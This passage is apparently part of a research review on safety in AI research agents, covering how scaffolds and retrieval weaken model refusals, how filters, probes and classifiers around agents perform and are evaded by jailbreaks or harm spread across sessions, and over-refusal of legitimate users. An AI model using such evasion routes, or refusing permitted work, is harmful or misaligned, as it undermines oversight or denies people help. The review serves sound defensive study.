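| Relevant page pasted into the prompt | 2.47 |
| Model fetches a relevant page and answers in the same turn | 2.66 |
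| Model fetches the page before it receives the harmful request | 2.44 |
| Model fetches an unrelated page | 1.72 |

Most of the increase occurred without any tool call, so it came from the relevant text and the instruction to use it. Fetching and answering in the same turn added a little more, perhaps because a model that has already started on a harmful request is less likely to refuse it. Even pages that warned against the harmful activity raised the average to 2.25. The harmful details in those answers were often absent from the page, so they must have come from the model's training.

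Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, gave five open models 346 harmful questions with different sets of Wikipedia articles. All five gave the most harmful answers when an article contained the requested information. Unrelated articles produced the fewest, fewer even than no articles at all, so a longer prompt alone does not explain the problem. (The low rate with unrelated articles may partly reflect models that looked for the answer in the documents and could not find it, which is different from being unwilling to help.)

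Articles that were on topic but lacked the answer had mixed effects, and the two studies agree on the models they both tested. In both studies, Qwen2.5-7B became clearly more harmful when given these articles, but Gemma-3-12B did not. The effect therefore seems to depend on the model, so a finding about one model may not hold for another.

These results conflict less with the ablation than they first appear to, because Chen and colleagues' judge checks only whether a report is a refusal, whereas the harm ratings also rise when an answer becomes more useful. Retrieval also made a clear difference in WebThinker on DeepREJECT, which, like the harm ratings, measures content.

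The studies also have different baselines. Adding a page to a chat model that still refuses most requests can remove many refusals. Removing retrieval from WebThinker may restore few, because the roles and the divided work remain. Lee and colleagues found something similar in two biomedical research agents, STELLA and Biomni, under an adaptive attack. With GPT-5.5 as the backbone, disabling STELLA's external tools changed the attack's success rate from 54% to 52%, and disabling Biomni's tools changed it from 56% to 60%. The rate for GPT-5.5 alone was 2%.

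Studies disagree on whether the content of the retrieved text matters. Yu and colleagues describe the loss of safety as largely independent of it, but in the experiment by Nawal and colleagues the effect disappeared when the page was unrelated to the request. A likely reason is that Yu and colleagues varied the number of documents and the accuracy of the search, but their agents always searched for something related to the request, so even a poor search would often have returned text on the topic.

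### From small open models to current frontier systems

Most of this evidence comes from open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, many of them from 2024 or 2025. When Nawal and colleagues repeated their test of warning pages on six commercial models, harm rose in all of them. The rise was less than 0.1 points for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet, and 0.39 and 0.61 for the two Gemini models, compared with 0.45 for the open models. These commercial models are also old now.

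Lee and colleagues provide the most useful recent comparison. They put four OpenAI models into five scaffolds for chemistry and biology and sent them 50 harmful chemistry requests. The table gives the share of requests that led to a harmful answer and the range across the five scaffolds. A plain request counts if any of three attempts produced a harmful answer.

| Backbone | Plain request, model alone | Plain request, in scaffolds | Adaptive attack, model alone | Adaptive attack, in scaffolds |
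|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 2% | 2–72% | 56% | 36–76% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4% | 4–50% | 2% | 38–60% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 10% | 8–28% | 10% | 28–66% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 4% | 2–4% | 2% | 8–30% |

On plain requests, the problem had almost disappeared in GPT-6-Luna, the newest of the four models, but under attack every scaffold still made it more harmful than it was alone. A scaffold can also improve a model's science score without weakening its safety on plain requests. With GPT-5.2, STELLA raised the score on a set of difficult science questions from 62% to 76% and left the rate of harmful answers at 2%. DrugAgent, the scaffold with the 72% rate, lowered the science score to 28%.

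GPT-6-Luna's rates were low even though it refused less often in DrugAgent, where its rate of explicit refusals fell from 46% to 9%. Its answers there did not become more harmful. The model may have given safe answers without refusing, or the agent may have failed for technical reasons. Lee and colleagues caution against relying on such failures for safety.

Even a newer model can stop refusing completely in a different kind of agent. In the robot experiments, GPT-6 Sol refused 76% of harmful requests in text but none when it controlled a physical robot. Controlling a robot arm is very different from searching the literature, so this result is only weak evidence of how often a research agent built on GPT-6 Sol would refuse.

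The findings from small open models are therefore a reasonable guide to what can go wrong in a current research agent, but they are poor evidence of how often it will. The explanation is harder to check than the behaviour, because outside researchers can count GPT-6-Luna's refusals, but only OpenAI, or someone it gives access to, can probe whether the model registers harm at the writing stage as QwQ-32B did.

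## How well do filters and monitors around the agent work?

A backbone model can detect that a request is harmful and still comply, so a developer may not want to rely on the model alone to refuse. Filters and monitors can reject a request, drop a hypothesis or discard a finished report even when the model would have continued.

The problems a check can catch depend largely on which text it reads. *Toward Reliable, Safe, and Secure LLMs for Scientific Applications* (Chaturvedi, Bergerson and Mallick, 2026) proposes controls at the outer boundary of a scientific agent, where requests enter and results leave, and a safety agent inside it that protects the messages between the other agents. The design is conceptual, and the paper reports no tests of it. The table below divides the inside of the system into more positions and applies a check at each position to the chemist's battery plan, which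 involves heating a flammable solvent on an open bench.

| Position of the check | Text it reads | Battery example |
|---|---|---|
| Research goal | The scientist's request and any attachments | The request is harmless, so the check should let it through |
| Hypotheses and discussion | Each idea and the agents' comments on it | The hot solvent appears, but perhaps not yet the open bench |
| Intermediate steps | One search, tool call or draft at a time | Each paper and each search is harmless by itself |
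| Final text | The complete plan | The full procedure is there, but a missing fume hood leaves no words to flag |

### The research goal

In *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025) tested the classifiers that decide whether Google's ideation agent accepts a goal. They compiled 1,200 adversarial goals on 40 topics and just over 2,000 safe ones, both with the help of frontier language models. They report that the system "successfully passed all checks", which presumably means it rejected every adversarial goal and accepted every safe one.

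Even a perfect result leaves room for some errors. If a classifier makes no mistakes on $n$ goals, the highest error rate $p$ that is still compatible with this result, at the usual 95% confidence, satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This gives rates of at most 0.25% for dangerous goals and 0.15% for safe ones. These would be excellent, but they apply only to goals like those in the test.

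The perfect score also suggests that the test contained few hard cases. A classifier that reads only the text cannot tell a fire-safety researcher from an arsonist posing as one, so it would have made mistakes if the test had included many such pairs. Gottweis and colleagues call the analysis preliminary. They have withheld the goals because of their sensitive content but offer them on request, so other researchers could check how difficult the goals are.

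A goal can also be much longer than a sentence. Co-Scientist accepts goals with hundreds of papers attached, and during a run the scientist can refine the goal, comment on hypotheses and add new ones. A check on the opening request doesn't cover these later inputs, so they need their own checks.

SafeScientist, a research agent by Zhu and colleagues, extends TinyScientist and runs on GPT-4o. Its four defences are a filter on the request, a safety agent in the group discussion, a monitor on tool calls, and an ethics reviewer for the draft paper. The filter combines two classifiers. LlamaGuard, a small language model that labels text as safe or unsafe, classifies the request by its meaning. SafeChecker checks for known attack patterns and 17 categories of risk, and labels the request "pass", "warning" or "reject". A warning means the research is risky but still worth exploring. The system refuses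 a request if either classifier rejects it.

Zhu and colleagues tested the filter on each SciSafetyBench task in plain form and in seven disguised forms. They report average rejection rates of 78.7% for the combined filter and 59.3% for LlamaGuard alone, including the plain requests. For the disguised requests only, the averages are 77.6% and 56.5%. GPT-4o with no filter refused about 25% of the disguised requests. The combined filter is clearly better than either alternative, but its rejection rate ranged from 54% to 100% depending on the disguise.

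The filter rejected 100% of the disguised tasks but only 86.7% of the same tasks in plain form, so it must have reacted partly to the disguise rather than the research. That is useful against a known type of attack, but the 100% figure is little evidence of whether the filter can recognise dangerous science.

Combining the classifiers also helped less than one might expect. If they made their mistakes independently, the share of requests that both missed would be the product of their separate miss rates, $m_1$ and $m_2$. On plain requests, LlamaGuard missed 20.8% and SafeChecker 15.8%:

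$$m_1 m_2 = 0.208 \times 0.158 \approx 0.033$$

The combined filter missed 13.3% of the 240 requests, four times as many as expected, because the classifiers tend to miss the same ones. Adding LlamaGuard to SafeChecker caught only six more requests.

The word "missed" is questionable here because the user means no harm in half of the 240 tasks. The filter rejected 208 of the plain requests, so even if it rejected all 120 from malicious users, it also rejected at least 88 (73%) of the 120 from well-meaning ones. SafeChecker has a label for risky research that deserves to go ahead, yet it rejected 202 of the tasks outright. Some of them may have been too dangerous to pursue whatever the user's intentions, but all of these refusals count as successes in the reported rejection rate.

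### Hypotheses and discussion

Checking hypotheses addresses the main weakness of a goal filter because it can catch the hot solvent that a harmless battery request leads to. According to Gottweis and colleagues, Co-Scientist reviews hypotheses for safety even after accepting the goal. If a hypothesis looks unsafe, the system keeps it out of the tournament, stops developing it and doesn't show it to the user, but continues with the others.

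The safety review is also well placed in the workflow. Co-Scientist's evolution agent often combines two promising hypotheses, and two safe ideas may form a dangerous one. The published pseudocode sends every evolved hypothesis back to the reflection agent as if it were new, so a safety review at that point would cover the combination. However, the pseudocode is simplified and omits the safety review. The reflection agent there checks novelty and plausibility, and the hypothesis then enters the tournament.

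Gottweis and colleagues argue that developers of systems like Co-Scientist must test each component independently, including the safety of intermediate and final hypotheses and the accuracy of internal filters. Their own adversarial test covers only the check on goals, not the review of hypotheses, so it doesn't estimate how many dangerous hypotheses Co-Scientist lets through or how many good ones it drops. A useful test would start from harmless goals known to have both safe and dangerous solutions, and count how many of each reach the user.

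Co-Scientist has another safeguard at a higher level: the meta-review agent, which summarises the research directions, also checks for unsafe ones and alerts the user. An alert is the right response for a chemist, who can then choose another solvent, but it does not stop an arsonist who already knows that the direction is dangerous.

Zhu and colleagues added a safety agent to the experts who discuss an idea in SafeScientist, and GPT-4o rated the safety of the resulting ideas on a scale up to 5. In biology, the score rose only from 2.31 to 2.54, and in medicine and chemistry it did not change. When the safety agent instead worked with the summariser, which writes the final version of the idea, the biology score reached 3.91. The average over six fields rose from 2.67 to 2.73 with the agent in the discussion and to 4.00 with the agent working with the summariser.

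A plausible reason is that the summary determines what the rest of the system will use. It can leave out a warning from the middle of a discussion, which is one comment among many, whereas an objection at the summary stage can change the summary itself.

These numbers need more caution than most, though. The table's caption in the May 2025 preprint describes each value as a placeholder, which may be left over from drafting or may mean that the table lacks the final results. Some values also look odd. A malicious agent at the summary stage brought the score to exactly 0.5, the lowest possible, in all six fields, yet the average score was slightly higher with both a malicious agent and a safety agent than with the safety agent alone. The idea that a safety agent works best next to whichever agent writes the result is sensible but needs a cleaner test.

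### Tool calls and intermediate steps

SafeScientist's tool monitor is a detector with domain knowledge and operating guidelines for the simulated laboratory equipment. Zhu and colleagues tested it with well-meaning users and with a malicious instructor who tried to persuade the agent to use the equipment dangerously. The table shows the share of tool calls that followed the safety rules and, in a smaller sample, the share that human evaluators judged both safe and correct.

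| Instructions | Followed the rules, without → with monitor | Safe and correct, without → with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Well-meaning user | 43.3% → 50.0% | 70.6% → 75.0% |
| Malicious instructor | 5.8% → 47.5% | 0% → 60.0% |

The monitor largely cancelled the effect of the malicious instructions, bringing the agent back to about the level it reached without them. It did much less about the agent's ordinary mistakes. With a well-meaning user, the gain was 6.7 points, or eight of 120 tasks, which could be due to chance, and half of the calls still broke the rules.

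An ideation agent makes few calls of this kind, but its experiment plans contain the same sort of detail, so a developer could run a similar check on their temperatures, quantities and containers. Writing the rules would be the hard part. Zhu and colleagues had to define hazardous settings for only 30 tools, whereas an ideation agent can propose any procedure in the literature.

Chen and colleagues built a more general monitor for the deep research agent WebThinker, with QwQ-32B as its backbone. The monitor uses their harmfulness probe, which had detected harm at the writing stage even though the model did not refuse. At the end of each stage, the probe scores its prompt and output. A score above 1.5 (about an 82% probability that the text is harmful) counts as one flag. After six flags, the monitor ends the run, discards the partial report and returns a refusal with a safer alternative.

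The share of requests that the judge model counted as answered fell from 42% to 5% on StrongREJECT and from 35% to 4% on JailbreakBench. These drops are the strongest evidence that a separate component can act on information that the backbone model has but does not use. The monitor also addresses the gradual build-up of harm within a run, because it adds up flags from different stages and can stop the run even if no single stage would justify stopping.

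The starting rates were measured on plain requests, so the test does not show how well the monitor would perform against deliberate attacks, including those Chen and colleagues designed. The probe's training data also included StrongREJECT examples, which may have improved its results on that test set. Most groups that rent a commercial model cannot use this monitor or any other probe.

More importantly, the experiment covers only harmful requests. Chen and colleagues warn that their policy of interrupting runs may block legitimate ones. How often this happens depends on the rate of false flags and the length of the run. If a harmless stage gets a false flag with probability $q$, and the $n$ stages are independent, the probability of stopping a legitimate run is

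$$P(\text{stop}) = \sum_{k=6}^{n} \binom{n}{k} q^k (1-q)^{n-k}$$

If a developer used this rule to check all 57 model calls in a three-round ResearchAgent run, a false-flag rate of 5% would stop about 6% of legitimate runs, and a rate of 10% would stop 51%. A threshold that works for a short report can therefore fail in a longer process. These figures also assume that flags are independent, which real flags would not be, because some projects use alarming vocabulary at every stage. A toxicologist might be unable to finish a run, while an astronomer, whose work hardly ever uses such vocabulary, would rarely notice the monitor.

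### The final text

A check on the final text is the first that can cover the whole plan. It may also need to include the request that produced the text, because a document can look harmless on its own.

Anthropic had this problem with its constitutional classifiers, which are trained on artificial examples generated from a written set of rules, the constitution. An earlier version used one classifier for requests and another for answers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that got past both, partly because the answer classifier didn't have access to the request. The new version replaces the pair with an exchange classifier, which uses the conversation as context to check the answer as the model writes it.

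Anthropic compared the versions by inviting people to try to make them answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an undefended model's answer. Testers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the old version and two in 226,000 against the new one. The new version's rate per query is less than half the old one's, but with only 15 vulnerabilities in total, chance alone would produce a gap at least this favourable to the new version about a quarter of the time. Full success also took longer against the new version. Four attacks got the old version to answer all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours of work, while the only attack to do so against the new version took 100 hours.

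The exchange classifier cost about 50% more to run than the old pair, so Cunningham and colleagues put a cheaper classifier in front of it. The cheap one reads everything and passes on whatever looks suspicious, about 10% of the traffic, to the better one. Because it does not refuse anything itself, it can afford many false alarms. It costs about a third as much per exchange as the better classifier. In units of the better classifier's cost, the average cost of an exchange is therefore

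$$\frac{1}{3} + 0.10 \times 1 \approx 0.43$$

and the cheap classifier accounts for 77% of it. Testers found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries against this arrangement, almost the same rate as for the exchange classifier alone. None of them answered all eight questions in full detail, but experts outside the bounty programme did find attacks that worked across the board, with substantial effort and automated tools.

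The final version reduces the cost further with linear probes. During training, Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's score over the last $M$ tokens (words or parts of words), where $h_t$ stands for the activations at token $t$:

$$\bar{z}_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1}\left(w \cdot h_{t-k} + b\right)$$

If one token out of ten scores 5 and the others score −1, the average is −0.4, which still counts as harmless. Averaging therefore trains the probe to respond to a run of suspicious tokens rather than a single alarming word. In the final system, a probe screens every exchange, and a probe combined with a separate classifier examines the flagged ones.

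This system used about one-fortieth of the computation of the original exchange classifier. When Anthropic ran it on real traffic without letting it block anything, it flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with a refusal rate of 0.38% for the earlier generation. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody found a method that got the defended model to answer all eight questions in as much detail as an undefended model. Even a successful attack may make the model less capable. Two attacks on the earlier classifiers reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other. A research plan produced under such an attack would probably be worse too, though the difference between the two results suggests that other attacks could reduce the model's abilities less.

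This is better evidence than exists for any of the agent-specific filters above, but only for keeping weapons information out of chat answers. It comes from chat exchanges, and a research agent's calls look different. The "request" may be a template with 20 abstracts in it, and the answer may be one paragraph of a report. The classifiers may still work on agents, because the call that writes the final plan usually contains the hypothesis and the collected notes, and an exchange classifier would read all of this together. Experiments on agents would need to test whether the classifiers stay as accurate on such long technical prompts.

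The subjects that the classifiers cover also limit them. A constitution about weapons of mass destruction gives a classifier no basis for flagging a plan that uses a flammable solvent on an open bench. A developer could add rules for ordinary laboratory hazards, but a classifier that looks for forbidden content would still have trouble detecting a missing precaution, such as a fume hood. A check for missing precautions would have to determine what a safe version of the plan requires and compare the two.

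### Several checks in one system

Each check covers different text, so the obvious solution is to use several. Zhu and colleagues compared SafeScientist with two earlier systems that also turn a research topic into a paper, AI Scientist and Agent Laboratory. The comparison used 20 biology tasks and covered literature review and writing, but not experiments. GPT-4o scored the safety of each paper, and every rejected task received a 5.

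If a system rejects a share $r$ of the tasks and its finished papers have an average safety score of $s$, its reported score is

$$S = 5r + (1-r)\,s$$

Solving for $s$ gives the last column of the table.

| System | Tasks rejected | Reported safety | Safety of finished papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist | 0% | 2.45 | 2.45 |
| Agent Laboratory | 15% | 2.45 | 2.0 |
| SafeScientist without request filter | 0% | 3.30 | 3.30 |
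| SafeScientist with SafeChecker | 90% | 4.83 | 3.3 |

Adding SafeChecker raised SafeScientist's safety score from 3.30 to 4.83 without making the finished papers any safer. SafeChecker rejected 18 of the 20 tasks. Each rejection counts as a 5 and the remaining papers still average 3.3, so the new score is $0.9 \times 5 + 0.1 \times 3.3 = 4.83$. A system that rejected every task would have scored a perfect 5. Rejections also affect the comparison between the two earlier systems, which appear equally safe only because Agent Laboratory turned away three tasks.

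The headline claim that SafeScientist improves safety by 35% is more interesting because it doesn't have this problem. Neither of the systems it compares rejected anything. GPT-4o gave papers from the version without the filter a higher safety score (3.30 compared with 2.45), and their overall quality was no worse (3.40 compared with 3.20). But this safety judge has a similar design to the ethics reviewer inside SafeScientist, and the system had already revised its papers to satisfy that reviewer. Some of the gain may therefore come from features that such reviewers score highly. Laboratory safety experts would need to check the papers to establish how much.

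The 20 tasks also do not show how the filter affects ordinary research, because all of them were designed to be risky. The quality scores for the filtered version are based on the two papers it completed.

Huang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety*, tested a larger set of guards on deep research agents. Their system, DeepResearchGuard, checks the request, the research plan, the retrieved sources and the final report. A guard rates each of these except the sources from 1 to 3 for severity. At severity 3, the guard stops the run or, if it is checking a plan, may ask for a new one. At lower levels, it edits the text and passes on the new version. Editing suits a case like the battery plan, which needs a safer solvent rather than a refusal.

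The test set has 828 requests, drawn largely from earlier safety benchmarks. The guards raised the share of successful defences from 40.3% to 56.8% on average across five backbone models, and the rate of unnecessary refusals fell from 12.4% to 6.4%. One possible explanation for the drop in refusals is that the guards rewrite borderline requests, which makes the backbone model less likely to refuse them.

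Even with all four guards, the system failed in more than 40% of cases. The table shows how often three of the guards missed a problem or raised a false alarm, as a range across the five models.

| Guard | Problems missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Request | 33–45% | 8–10% |
| Plan | 10–15% | 16–58% |
| Final report | 41–61% | 0–6% |

The guard on retrieved sources did worst, with detection rates of 11% to 35%. The poor result for the final-report guard is more surprising, since it checks the complete text. Earlier guards may have already stopped or cleaned up the obvious cases, leaving it with the difficult ones. Its false-alarm rate is very low, so a stricter setting might catch more without raising too many false alarms.

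Huang and colleagues also added the guards one at a time, with o4-mini as the backbone. The request guard raised the success rate from 32.4% to 45.1%, the plan guard to 48.4%, the source guard to 50.1% and the report guard to 53.7%. The request guard contributed more than half of the total gain, but it was added first, so its share includes cases that a later guard might also have caught. Most of the harmful requests also stated their purpose at the start. If an ideation agent turned a harmless goal into a dangerous plan, the later guards would have to catch nearly all of these plans.

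The choice of guard model mattered about as much as the later guards did. Replacing o4-mini with GPT-5 as the guard raised the success rate to 62.5% and slightly lowered over-refusal, to 5.9%.

As with SafeScientist's two classifiers, multiplying the separate miss rates greatly underestimates how many problems get through. For o4-mini, the whole system failed in 46% of cases, while the miss rates of the guards on the request, plan and report multiply to only about 2% ($0.36 \times 0.10 \times 0.61$). The figures are not fully comparable, because the plan guard also judges whether a plan is well constructed, and the test set includes malformed and oversized requests. Still, both studies suggest that similar language models with similar instructions fail on similar cases. A probe, a set of laboratory rules and a human expert might work better together than three language models, even if each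 was less accurate alone.

When a guard's confidence falls below a threshold, DeepResearchGuard asks the user to confirm the decision, and the user can mark the content as safe. This works well for the chemist, who knows more about the project than the guard does. But someone other than the user has to review suspected misuse, because otherwise the arsonist could approve the content that the guard is supposed to block.

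### Harm spread over several sessions

Each check discussed so far covers a single request or run, but a person could spread a harmful project over days or weeks, in sessions that each look like ordinary research. This would extend Tang and colleagues' "divide and conquer" approach across many runs.

Some of the systems above handle a smaller version of the problem. An exchange classifier can connect pieces of text within one conversation. Chen and colleagues' monitor adds up flags within one run, and DeepResearchGuard becomes stricter if severity rises from stage to stage or it finds two serious problems within a short period. These methods work because all the evidence is in a single conversation or run. A count that resets with each run cannot connect one session to the next.

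DeepResearchGuard also stores earlier cases and its decisions about them in a long-term memory. When a new request arrives, each guard looks up the most similar cases. This can make its decisions more consistent, but the parts of a harmful project may not resemble one another. A search for similar text would link two questions about the same solvent more easily than it would link a question about a solvent to one about a building's ventilation. The published results compare the system with different guards switched on, but do not isolate the effect of the memory. The tests also use individual queries rather than long projects.

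Adding up warning scores across sessions would be simple but unfair to heavy users. A toxicologist who uses the agent every day for a year will collect more flags than a malicious user who needs five sessions. A monitor would instead need to read summaries of earlier sessions and judge whether the pieces together form something dangerous. A developer could in principle use a research agent's own ability to connect scattered findings for this. The judgement would be difficult, and it would have to allow for the fact that most long research projects also consist of small steps towards an unstated goal.

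Any such monitor needs records that link sessions to a user or an institution. Co-Scientist logs all of its activity for later analysis and auditing, and Google initially gave access to selected scientists, so Google has at least the data to build such records. A group that runs an open-source agent on its own computers may keep no such records, and nobody outside the group could inspect them if it did. A commercial provider can link only the sessions on its own service. Confidentiality is a further problem for the provider, because the scientists with the most legitimate reasons to work on dangerous subjects may also be the least willing to let a company store and compare their unpublished ideas.

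## Can safety be trained into the research agent itself?

Anyone who runs an open-source agent can switch off its filters and monitors. Safety training instead changes the backbone model, so its effects should persist in any scaffold. In practice, refusals often fail to carry over from chat to agents, so developers may be training the wrong behaviour or using the wrong examples.

Refusal training teaches a model when to decline. A developer can instead train a model on the content of its answers, so that they contain as little dangerous detail as possible. Such a model doesn't have to distinguish a fire-safety researcher from an arsonist, because it can explain to both how battery fires start and leave out whatever would help somebody start one. It should also lose less safety in a scaffold that weakens refusals.

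### OpenAI's safe completions

Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how OpenAI trained GPT-5 this way. They wanted to correct a weakness in o3, which OpenAI had trained to refuse. When they asked o3 for the same technical information about pyrotechnics in two wordings, it refused the malicious-sounding one and fully answered the neutral one.

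The training has two stages. Every training prompt belongs to a safety category, such as privacy or illicit behaviour, with a written policy. In the first stage, a reasoning model receives the prompt together with the policy and chooses one of three responses:

- a full answer, if the request is harmless;
- a safe completion, which gives general guidance without operational detail, if the policy restricts the subject but does not rule it out;
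- a refusal with a short reason and constructive alternatives, if no part of the request is safe to fulfil.

A judge model discards the unsafe answers. OpenAI then trains the new model on the remaining examples, including the written reasoning, but removes the policy from the prompt. The model therefore has to learn to apply the policy when it isn't in the prompt.

The second stage is reinforcement learning. One reward model scores how well the answer complies with the policy, $s$, and another scores how helpful it is, $h$, both from 0 to 1. The reward is

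$$r = h \times s$$

An answer can earn a high helpfulness score by doing what the user asked or by offering a useful alternative. The table illustrates this with invented scores for answers to an ambiguous question about battery fires.

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full technical detail | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| General causes and precautions | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |

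Because the helpfulness and safety scores are multiplied, a slightly unsafe answer can still get a higher reward than a safe one. For example, an answer with a helpfulness of 0.95 and a safety of 0.7 would get 0.67, more than the careful reply in the last row. The method therefore depends on the safety score falling steeply as the dangerous detail increases.

For illicit behaviour, the policy's test is whether an answer would make harmful action materially easier. Yuan and colleagues list ideation among the kinds of help that can do this, so the policy should cover a harmful research proposal. It does not obviously cover the chemist's battery plan, where nobody intends wrongdoing. If the plan left out a fume hood, that might lower only the helpfulness score, and only if the reward model detected the omission.

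Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their safety training and tested them on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT traffic. Safe-completion training made answers to dual-use prompts safer. On malicious prompts, safety stayed about the same overall but fell slightly for prompts about illicit behaviour. In a separate test, human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy judged 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

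The remaining failures also became milder. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, a model judge rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 and o3 differ in much more than safety training, but the two controlled models showed a shift in the same direction. All of these results come from chat.

OpenAI has since extended the approach to agents. The main safety measure in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is the safe completion rate, the share of cases in which neither the model's response nor its actions violate policy. One set of tests scores the model's tool use as well as its final message, and GPT-6 Astra did better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Lee and colleagues' tests of GPT-6-Luna in science agents are consistent with this. The model refused far less often in one scaffold than alone, but it did not give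 more harmful answers.

OpenAI still counts refusals in some of its jailbreak tests, however, and it trained GPT-6 Astra so that the company can make the model refuse more dual-use requests from users OpenAI has flagged as high-risk. This partly addresses the problem of not knowing who is asking. The company also lists creative ideation among the main bottlenecks for an expert trying to develop a novel pathogen, but its four current tests for that level of biological capability all require predictions from data, not research ideas.

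*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a broader move in post-training research from bare refusals to explanations and safer alternatives. Its own method keeps the model's decision to refuse but changes the content of the refusal.

### o3 and GPT-5.4 on SciHazard

Li and colleagues interpret their SciHazard results as evidence for training models on the content of their answers. In their comparison, o3 refused 82.2% of the time and had a response-level harm score of 3.372, while GPT-5.4 refused 18.8% of the time and scored 1.783. They call o3's kind of safety "refusal-dominant" and describe it as a brittle barrier. The comparison roughly matches the difference in training, because GPT-5.4 is a successor of GPT-5.

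As long as o3's refusals hold, though, its average harm is lower (0.597 against 1.440). If the harmfulness of o3's answers stayed the same, its refusal rate $\rho$ would have to fall to the point where

$$(1-\rho) \times 3.372 = 1.440, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \rho \approx 57\%$$

A research agent can weaken refusals this much. o3 Deep Research refused 45.0% of the questions and had an average harm of 1.601, higher than GPT-5.4's in chat. But GPT-5.4 might also refuse less as an agent. If it never refused and its answers were otherwise the same, its average harm would be 1.783, slightly higher than o3 Deep Research's. The figures therefore support a narrower conclusion than Li and colleagues draw. GPT-5.4 loses less safety when refusals fail, but it is not necessarily the safer choice for an agent.

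The 17.8% of questions that o3 answered may also be unrepresentative of the full set. If GPT-5.4's answers to these questions were as harmful as o3's, averaging 3.372, its answers to the others would need to average about 1.02 to produce its overall figure, which is possible. The published averages are therefore not enough to show that o3 gives more harmful answers than GPT-5.4 to the same questions.

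Other evidence makes it likely that the two models really differ. On the four-point scale for executability, o3's answers averaged 3.234 and GPT-5.4's 1.455, so GPT-5.4 usually left out most of the critical steps. Consistent with this, o3 gave a full answer to the neutrally worded pyrotechnics question. Scoring both models on only the questions that both answered would settle whether the difference is real.

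A model can both refuse many harmful questions and give less harmful answers when it does respond. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 59.6% of the harmful questions and had a response-level harm of only 1.947, for an average of 0.779, but it also refused more than half of the legitimate questions. Across the 19 chat models, refusal rates and response-level harm correlate at about 0.70. This could mean that developers who rely on refusals neglect the content of answers, or that models that refuse more end up answering a different set of questions.

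### From written refusals to tool calls

If the problem is that refusals do not carry over to tools, more refusal training might help. Nawal and colleagues tested this in a pilot published in October 2026. They trained each of the seven small open models from their web-page retrieval study on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 harmless requests with ordinary answers. None of the examples contained a tool call. They then offered the models the retrieval tool with 296 different harmful requests.

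| Model | Change in harmful calls | Legitimate calls after training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | down 19.6 points | at least 94.9% |
| Hermes-3 | down 54.8 points | at least 94.9% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | down 61.5 points | at least 94.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | down | 80.7% |

The first three results are encouraging because the models learned from text-only examples to withhold tool calls. Llama-3.2-3B also made fewer harmful calls, but its rate of legitimate calls had been 100% before training. The other three models' results are hard to use because Qwen2.5-7B produced repeated fragments of tool calls, while Granite-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B stopped calling the tool even for harmless requests.

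Even after successful training, Llama-3.1-8B would still fetch the page for about half of the harmful requests, and the other two models for nearly 30%, judging by the rates before training. Nawal and colleagues used one training recipe and one random seed per model, so another run might give different results.

Another experiment in the same study may explain why the training worked unevenly. Nawal and colleagues found the direction in each model's activations associated with written refusal and pushed the activations along it. Compared with a push in a random direction, this reduced tool calls by 71.4 points in Mistral-Nemo-12B but increased them by 11.9 points in Qwen2.5-7B. The link between refusing in words and withholding a tool call evidently differs between models. Nawal and colleagues propose comparing refusal training with training on tool calls, and with a combination of the two.

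### Training on whole search runs

*SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2025) trained small search agents on complete runs, including the reasoning, search queries and final answer. The training set combined 79,168 ordinary questions with 12,204 adversarial prompts from the WildTeaming collection. The agent earned a reward for answering an ordinary question correctly. An unsafe answer to an adversarial prompt scored −1.5, and a safe one scored between 1 and 4 depending on its helpfulness.

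The agent also received a small reward for each query. Apart from an overall scale factor and a formatting penalty, the reward for a run on an adversarial prompt was

$$R = r_{\text{final}} + 0.01 \sum_{t} 0.9^{\,t-1}\, v(q_t)$$

where $v(q_t)$ is 1 if a judge model considers the $t$-th query safe and −3.5 if it considers it unsafe. Three unsafe queries cost the agent less than 0.1 in total. Even this small amount helped, probably because the training assigns it to the query itself and does not wait for the final answer. The table shows the share of harmful answers from a model with seven billion parameters on three test sets.

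| Agent | Redteaming Resistance Benchmark | StrongREJECT | WildTeaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only for correct answers | 32.4% | 36.3% | 87.3% |
| Same agent, unsafe searches blocked | 30.5% | 31.1% | 84.7% |
| Safety training without query reward | 8.9% | 5.8% | 3.6% |
| Full safety training | 2.2% | 0.2% | 1.9% |

Safety training lowered the rates far more than blocking unsafe searches did, and accuracy on ordinary questions stayed about the same. Earlier training to search for correct answers had raised the share of StrongREJECT requests that the agent answered harmfully by nine points, from 27.3%.

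The result is less promising for research because the agent had largely learned not to search when a request looked harmful. On StrongREJECT, the share of runs with any search fell from 68.6% to 4.9%. An ideation agent usually starts from a harmless goal and has to search, so this behaviour would protect it much less.

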